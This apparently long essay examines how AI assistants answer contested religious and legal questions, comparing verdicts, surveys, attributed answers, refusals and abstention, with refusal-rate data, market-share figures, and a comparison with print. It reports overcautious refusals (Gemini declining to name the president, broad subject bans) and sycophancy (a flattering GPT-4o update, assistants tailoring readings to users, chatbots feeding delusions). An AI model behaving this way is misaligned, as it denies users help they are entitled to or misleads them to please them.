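Theologians can warn a company about mistakes its engineers wouldn't notice, such as treating one denomination's practice as that of all Christians. But a group of fifteen Christians can't say what a Hindu in Bangladesh would find missing. The company also decides whom to invite and whether to follow their advice, so consultation could easily give more influence to religions that are already well organised.

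Readers who answered Scientific American's question in May and June 2026 disagreed sharply, though their comments aren't a representative sample. Several wanted only secular thinkers involved. One proposed that Claude answer according to the questioner's stated beliefs, as "Claude the Imam", "Claude the Rabbi" or "Claude the Atheist". Under this proposal, theologians wouldn't have to agree with each other, because they would only have to describe their own traditions.

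### Three questions answered four ways

How much authority an answer gives away, and to whom, depends on the question as well as the type of response. Consider three users.

The first had a Catholic baptism as a baby, now attends a Baptist church, and asks whether he needs to be baptised again. The Catholic Church teaches that baptism can't be repeated. Baptists hold that only a believer can receive it, so in their view he hasn't been baptised yet.

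The second asks how old the universe is.

The third runs a café. Her lease "shall run for five years, and thereafter for successive five-year terms, unless terminated by one year's notice". She is in the second year and asks whether her landlord can give notice now. The notice clause could apply to the whole lease or only to the renewals. Two Canadian companies fought over almost identical wording in a contract for the use of utility poles. In 2006 Canada's telecoms regulator relied on the second comma to rule that notice was possible during the first five years. The next year it reversed the decision because the French version of the contract did not allow this.

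| Response | Second baptism | Age of the universe | Café lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | He doesn't need one | About 13.8 billion years | The landlord can't give notice yet |
| Survey of views | Catholics say no, Baptists say yes | Cosmologists say 13.8 billion years, some creationists about 6,000 | Notice may apply to the whole lease or only to renewals |
| Attributed answer | The Catholic Church teaches that one baptism is enough | Young-earth creationists date creation to about 6,000 years ago | Canada's regulator read similar wording both ways |
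| Refusal | The assistant doesn't discuss religion | The assistant doesn't discuss origins | The assistant doesn't interpret contracts |

### What verdicts and surveys do

When an AI assistant gives a verdict on baptism, its maker becomes an interpreter of scripture. If ChatGPT told every user that one baptism is enough, OpenAI would be siding with the Catholic Church against the Baptists in a four-century-old dispute, though it holds no office in either church. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for not training models to obey only the instructions the company thinks are good for society. Such training would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

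An AI company gains hardly any authority from a definite answer about the age of the universe. Cosmologists published the measurements behind the figure, and the user can check it in any recent textbook.

The café owner's case falls in between. A court could overrule the assistant, but she may never go to court. If the assistant wrongly tells her that she is safe until the fifth year, she might spend her savings on a new kitchen and then lose the premises. The best argument for giving her a verdict is that she has to decide about the kitchen either way, and a vague answer doesn't help her do that. This argument would justify telling her which reading seems stronger and how confident the assistant is, as long as it also tells her that the other reading is arguable.

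A survey suits her better than it suits either of the other users. She learns that the clause is unclear and can ask the landlord to confirm its meaning in writing before she buys anything. This gives her some bargaining power she wouldn't have had if she had taken the landlord's word for it.

An answer that surveys churches' views on baptism leaves the decision with the user and whichever pastor he consults, but the company still chooses which churches to mention. Quakers and the Salvation Army don't baptise with water at all. Latter-day Saints rebaptise converts from other churches, and the Vatican ruled in 2001 that Latter-day Saint baptism is invalid. A two-line survey would therefore mislead a former Latter-day Saint who wanted to become a Catholic, since the Catholic Church would baptise him.

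The survey in the table creates false balance about the age of the universe. It gives each figure one clause, which implies that the evidence leaves the question open. But the creationist date belongs in an answer about how people read Genesis. An assistant can usually tell from the wording which question a user is asking, and if it can't, it can give the measured age and mention that some believers date creation differently.

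*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a more careful kind of survey, which shows labelled readings side by side, each with its assumptions and evidence, and treats them all as proposals for a person to judge. This is meant to prevent what Razeghi, a computer scientist at Harvard, calls "interpretive misplacement", in which people treat a model's reading as the settled meaning of a text. It happens when the model's answer doesn't state its sources and assumptions, leaves out other defensible readings, or gives readers no way to find the passages behind it.

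For baptism, this would mean telling the user that Catholics point to the households baptised in Acts and that Baptists reply that Acts mentions no infants in them, and citing the verses, so the user could see why the churches disagree. Razeghi's paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether people would read that much. A researcher could find out by showing some users a verdict and others the labelled readings, then asking them a week later whether Christians disagree about the question.

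### Whose tradition to name

Attributed answers avoid most of these problems if the assistant knows whose view the user wants. The man asking about baptism has ties to two churches, so the Catholic answer alone would leave out the congregation he now belongs to. The café owner needs the law of the place where her lease applies, and a Canadian regulator's decision may have no legal force there.

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. Of a thousand people asking whether they need a second baptism, some would be Catholics with doubts about their baptism, some would be joining a Baptist church, and a few might be writing an essay. No single church's answer would suit them all. A short summary of what different churches teach, followed by a question about which church baptised them and which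 they want to join, would serve nearly everyone.

The assistant may already know the user's faith from earlier conversations or stored memories. The 2026 Model Spec has new guidance on how these should inform ChatGPT's understanding of a user. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should avoid drawing too much from such context, and should work it in silently or naturally when possible. Using a memory silently does no harm when the memory is that someone is vegetarian. But if the assistant remembers that a user is Baptist and gives the Baptist reading without a label, the answer will look settled, and the user may think all Christians agree. The assistant should say which church's reading it is giving, even when it is sure of the user's faith.

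Companies have a commercial reason to leave the label off. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, OpenAI has noted that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer those that match their own politics. If the same is true of religion, which seems likely, training could produce an assistant that tells Catholics that the Catholic reading is correct and Baptists that the Baptist reading is. Each church would seem to gain authority, but its members' confidence would come from a product built to please them.

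An attributed answer can also be wrong. TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* mentions a Catholic "priest GPT" that told users they could baptise babies in Gatorade. This was probably Father Justin, a chatbot that the American group Catholic Answers released in 2024 and changed to a lay character within days. Catholic law requires real water, so a parent who followed the chatbot's advice would have thought the Church approved of a baptism that was invalid.

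### The case for refusing

Refusal makes most sense where an institution makes the final decision. A Baptist congregation will apply its own rule about whether to admit the first user, so he will have to ask the pastor anyway. The pastor can also find out why the user is asking. If he is frightened that his first baptism didn't work, he may need reassurance more than an account of the doctrine.

Refusing is also the simplest way to treat all religions alike. The company doesn't have to rank the churches, choose which ones to list or guess what the user believes. If a model has a hidden bias towards one school or church, as several appear to, a refusal keeps that bias from reaching millions of people.

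But a refusal strengthens whoever already has authority over the user. For a contented churchgoer that is a pastor he trusts, but for the café owner it is the landlord, who probably had a lawyer write the lease. One Hindu interviewed in Bangladesh used AI because caste rules barred him from touching certain scriptures, and a refusal would have sent him back to the people who enforced those rules. England's Parliament intended that result in 1543, when it barred labourers and most women from reading the Bible. A company whose AI refuses to discuss scripture may only want to avoid complaints, but it would leave some users just as dependent on the clergy.

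People who get a refusal may also turn to a worse source, such as a forum or a less careful chatbot. The number who do so is important for any company considering a ban on a subject, and the company could estimate it by asking users what they did next.

OpenAI's claim that refusal is a form of agenda is too broad. Refusing to answer implies a position when the speaker would normally answer. A pharmacist who won't discuss baptism isn't taking a side on it, because nobody expects a pharmacist to discuss it. But a general-purpose assistant helps with divorce, grief and tax, so if it refuses to discuss religion, users may reasonably conclude that its maker thinks religion is unfit for discussion. Refusing questions about one religion while answering them about another would be worse. An assistant built only for booking appointments could decline questions about either religion without implying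 a position.

Broad refusal rules also block answers to simple factual questions. Before the 2024 elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about politics and sent users to its search engine instead. TechCrunch found in March 2025 that Gemini still sometimes wouldn't name the sitting US president. Similarly, an assistant with a rule against interpreting scripture might decline to say which book of the Bible contains the Sermon on the Mount.

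### When to abstain

Abstention is easier to defend because it depends on how likely the model is to be right, not on the subject. Suppose a right answer about the lease gains the café owner one point, a wrong one loses her four, and no answer scores zero. If the assistant is right with probability p, answering is worth p − 4(1 − p) on average, or 5p − 4. This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.8, so an assistant with a 70% chance of being right should abstain. If she has nobody else to ask, getting no answer also loses her points, and the threshold falls.

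The calculation works only if the assistant can estimate roughly how often it is right. Models have often done this badly. In the tests on Islamic law, for example, one abstained far more in Arabic than in English. The calculation also requires that a right answer exist. A court could settle what the lease means, but Catholics and Baptists would not both accept any probability that one of them is right about baptism. An assistant that says "I don't know" about baptism would mislead the user, because it can describe what each church teaches.

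An assistant that abstains should say what it needs to answer. In the Canadian dispute, the missing document was the French version of the contract. The café owner may have pasted only one clause of a long lease, and another clause might define "terminated" or specify when notice can be given. If the assistant asks for the rest, she can get a better answer a minute later.

### How often assistants refuse

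Measurements from 2025, most of them about politics, suggest that outright refusal of contested questions had become uncommon. Meta reported that Llama 3.3 refused 7% of questions on debated political and social topics, and Llama 4 less than 2%. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of requests for help, with each pair written from opposite political sides. In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, Grok 4 refused almost none, and Llama 4 refused 9%.

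Llama 4's two figures probably differ because the companies used different prompts and counted refusals differently. Meta was also testing its own model, while Anthropic was testing a competitor's. In the test covering seven schools of Islamic law, models hardly ever declined to answer, and wrong answers were far more common than refusals.

Rumours that a chatbot will refuse to answer can also cause alarm. In late October 2025 OpenAI updated its usage policies, which forbid tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Posts soon spread claiming that ChatGPT would no longer discuss law or health. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied that this wasn't true and that the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

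People seem to dislike flat refusals. In a 2025 experiment with 480 participants, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues compared ways for a model to respond to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without the risky details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with refusing outright. Users' actual motives had little effect on their reactions. Questions about baptism are much less dangerous than those in the experiment, so refusing to answer them would probably seem even less reasonable. In Barna's surveys, too, few pastors or churchgoers wanted AI to avoid disputed passages.

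Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to 30 political questions. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers were more ambivalent and people saw less slant in them. Republicans, who had most often seen the models as biased against them, became slightly more interested in using them. Believers who suspect that assistants are biased against their religion might react the same way, but we can't assume so, because a devout user may see a balanced answer about the resurrection as slanted.

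## Whether AI fragments or concentrates interpretation

A company's rules on neutrality matter much more if most people use its assistant than if they choose among fifty. Commentators disagree about whether AI will spread interpretation out or concentrate it. Some expect it to free readers from professional interpreters, as print did in Germany. Others expect it to reverse that effect by concentrating interpretation in a few companies, or in the expert opinion their models pass on.

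### Two forecasts

People who expect AI to free readers mostly write about technology in general. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, introduces its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) with examples of small groups that built their own AI, including a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for the Māori language. "None of them asked permission," Krikorian writes, "and none of them could have rented this." In *Chatbots are social media on steroids*, reproduced by News Sniffer, the columnist John Naughton calls generative AI a platform for "permissionless innovation", like the web on which volunteers built Wikipedia, though, as the title suggests, he is not celebrating it.

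The two writers' argument extends easily to clergy and lawyers, though neither writer mentions them. The Hindu who used AI to get around caste rules and the tenant who won her appeal with ChatGPT's help didn't ask permission either.

The philosopher Dan Williams expects the opposite. In a March 2026 essay quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), he calls models "a technocratising force" that will "shift influence back towards expert opinion" after social media moved it away. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams thinks models can do this better than human experts because they answer each person's own question patiently and without condescension. He also builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's description of models as "epistemically converging", meaning that they bring people's views of reality closer together.

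The *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), describes the printing press and TikTok as "fundamentally democratising and polarising". He thinks AI probably belongs with radio and television, which gave elites and experts a monopoly.

This forecast suits science better than religion because it depends on experts agreeing. A model that follows expert opinion would have a clear position on climate change, but it would have to choose between Catholic and Baptist theologians on the meaning of the rock in Matthew's Gospel. Williams also concedes that expert opinion is often biased.

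Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, compare the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo with technology companies' content moderation, and conclude that AI platforms "reproduce ecclesiastical gate-keeping at previously unimaginable speed and scale". They also note that believers trusted the Church they relied on, whereas in a survey of 30 European countries, 54% of people relied on feeds filtered by AI but only 28% had high trust in them.

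The modern half of their comparison is mainly about social networks removing posts, which differs from an assistant explaining a verse. Another difference is that the Church could put Galileo under house arrest, while someone who dislikes ChatGPT's reading can switch to Gemini. How much protection the option to switch gives depends on how many assistants there are and how much their answers differ.

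### How many companies supply the answers

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb to compare visits to seven chatbot websites. In October 2026 ChatGPT had 56.6% of the visits, down from 76.5% in February 2025, while Gemini had 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. Dividing one by the sum of the squared shares gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make the market just as concentrated. That number rose from about 1.7 to about 2.5 over those twenty months.

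Counting apps as well as websites gives a very different result. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that no rival reached 10% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, which makes the market about as concentrated as one with 1.5 equal-sized companies. Both estimates draw on Similarweb's data, so the apps probably explain most of the difference. By a third measure, ChatGPT accounted for 76.85% of chatbot referrals to other websites in April 2026, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026).

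These figures leave out some large services, including Meta AI inside Meta's own apps, so ChatGPT's true share is lower. The leader also varies by country. According to Momentic, Gemini was slightly ahead in Italy, and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek had 32.1% of visits in Russia. Still, a handful of companies supply most of the answers, whereas early printing was spread over scores of cities.

Open-weight models could loosen this hold. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model and train it further. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average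 lag since January 2026 at about four months.

A seminary or a legal aid charity could therefore run a model nearly as good as ChatGPT. The main obstacles are practical. Developers in Mozilla's survey got open models into working products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, and the difficulty they named most often was computing costs. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, but its customers are mostly developers. A parishioner will probably use whatever model is already on their phone. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla checked came with the full recipe for its training data, so a church that adapted one could not be sure what the model had learned from.

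### How alike the answers are

Rival printers in the 1510s mattered because they published things the printer with the city council's contract would not. A third or fourth AI assistant adds little if it gives the same answers as the first.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They measured the similarity between answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, as Arbel and Hoffman did for "flood". The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

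*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for judging these similarity scores. It reports that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, since that study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. They also found that changing the prompt could make the answers more varied.

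*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 open-weight models' answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages with answers that volunteers had written.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which may account for part of the gap. Davey and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation when they compared a model with itself, but did not repeat that check when comparing different models. They also point out that most people hear from many other people but consult only one model. For those people, the relevant comparison is between the first and last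 rows.

Shared mistakes matter more for interpretation than shared metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. One pair, with no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. If the retired woman gets a wrong reading of her flood clause from one assistant and checks it with another, she may well get the same wrong reading and take it as confirmation.

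*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that this happens because companies train similar kinds of model on overlapping collections of web text, then adjust them by similar methods. The models may also share values. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reviews studies in which models' default moral views resembled those of the United States and of English-speaking, Protestant countries in Europe. That could lead many assistants to favour the same reading of a scripture without any company intending it.

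There is also evidence that models differ. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 116 short moral scenarios and found that each company's models weighed moral concerns such as harm and loyalty in their own way. Models tested on religious conversion also favoured different faiths, and those tested on Islamic law favoured different legal schools.

None of the similarity studies measured how often two assistants give the same reading of a disputed text. The IslamicMMLU researchers already have every model's choices where the schools differ, so they could measure this just by comparing those choices question by question.

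### Answers that fit the user

If an assistant tells believers what they already think, one company could serve everybody without making their readings more alike. The direct evidence for this is thin. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 study of "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity. Models have changed a lot since then, but OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update that flattered users shows that the problem can reach the public. Models don't always move towards the user's view, however, as the small Llama model asserted the climate consensus more strongly to sceptics.

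Language Log contrasts Burn-Murdoch's forecast with a darker possibility, citing an article on "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot appears to feed a user's delusions. Such cases are presumably rare, but a milder form could be common. If a man thinks the Book of Revelation describes his own town, an assistant might help him refine the theory, whereas a pastor would have changed the subject.

If assistants flatter their users, both forecasts would be partly true. Readings would stay as varied as before or become more varied, while one company gained control over how people arrive at them. That company could also switch from flattering its users to steering them. Researchers could check for tailoring by asking an assistant about the rock as a Catholic, as a Baptist and as a user who mentions no religion, then comparing the readings it endorses.

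### Assistants that states and churches build

Some institutions would rather not depend on the large companies. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The Māori speech models are licensed so that the recordings stay with the communities that gave them. Neither project interprets scripture or law, but they show that a small country or a language community can build AI and set its own terms for it.

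Most religious assistants add a library or a set of instructions to someone else's model, which is cheaper than building their own. Magisterium AI probably works this way. According to Momentic, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, 12,000 times the highest monthly figure that Magisterium AI's maker claimed in 2025.

These assistants keep traditions apart, which favours fragmentation. Within a tradition they may concentrate interpretation, since a Catholic who once asked a parish priest, an aunt or a friend can now get an answer straight from Roman documents. If the company that supplies the underlying model changes it, a church's assistant may change too, especially on questions that the church's library doesn't cover. A church that downloads an open-weight model avoids this, because nobody else can alter its copy.

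Governments have more money and can restrict competition. Chinese people mostly use domestic assistants, which have to follow the state's content rules. If other governments did the same, the world would have several authorities but most people would have only one, rather like Germany after 1555.

### An illustration with four schools

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four schools of law each have 25% of believers and that half of all believers adopt whatever ruling an assistant gives. A school's new share is then half its old share, from the believers who ignore the assistant, plus half the rate at which the assistant gives that school's ruling. In one row of the table, this rate is 35.6%, the share of IslamicMMLU questions on which GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling. The Hanbali school's share would then rise from 25% to 30.3% (12.5% plus 17.8%).

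| What the assistant does | Favoured school | Each other school |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each believer the ruling of their own school | No favourite | 25% |
| Favours one school 35.6% of the time | 30.3% | 23.2% on average |
| Always gives one school's ruling | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Two equally popular assistants, each always giving a different school's ruling | 37.5% for each of the two | 12.5% |

The 30.3% is an average over many questions, so it understates the possible shift on any one of them. GPT-5.1 chose one ruling per question, and it chose the Hanbali one 35.6% of the time. If it gives everyone who asks about the funeral prayer the same answer, 62.5% of believers end up with that answer, whichever school it comes from. Even with a perfectly balanced model, which would leave each school with 25% on average, one ruling would crowd out the others on every question.

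The calculation assumes that the people who adopt the assistant's ruling come equally from all four schools, that they never ask anyone else, and that the assistant gives only one ruling. If it set out all four, the shares might hardly change. Nobody knows what fraction of believers adopt an assistant's answers, and half is probably too high for now. The calculation also leaves out later effects. Scholars might respond by teaching their own school's rulings more actively, or believers might post the assistant's ruling online, where it would become training text for later models and strengthen the lean toward that ruling.

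### Where the comparison with print fails

Both forecasts start from a simple picture of print as a liberating technology, but German printers also worked for the Church, the new Protestant authorities and witch-hunters. Whether print fragmented authority depended on who controlled the printers and what sold.

AI also differs from print in ways that limit how well the comparison supports either forecast. Everyone who bought the same edition of Luther's New Testament read the same words, including his opponents, who noticed that he had added "alone" to Romans 3:28. Luther had to defend the word in print in 1530. An AI assistant answers each reader privately, in wording that may never recur. If it adds a similar word when explaining Romans, critics have no common copy to point to, and the reader cannot know what it told other readers.

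Printed books were also hard to take back. The imperial ban on Luther's works in 1521 came after printers had sold hundreds of thousands of copies. A company can change its assistant overnight for everyone who uses it, as xAI's edits to Grok's instructions showed. Torkestani and Mansouri observe that people could read the Inquisition's decrees in church squares, while changes to AI systems spread silently. The speed also makes errors easier to correct. Copies of the *Malleus* stayed on magistrates' shelves for decades with their errors, whereas a company that learns its assistant is misstating a Hanafi ruling can correct it within days.

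Torkestani and Mansouri propose an international public register that would record each model's versions and the policies applied to it. Scholars could use it to see when an answer might have changed, but not how. For that, someone would also have to ask each assistant the same few hundred questions every month and publish the replies. Critics would then have something like the editions that Luther's opponents could buy.

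The confessional may be a closer precedent for AI than the printing press. Priests answered people one at a time, in private, under rules set by Rome. But Rome had to rely on many thousands of priests, who knew the people they advised and could quietly soften a rule they thought was wrong.
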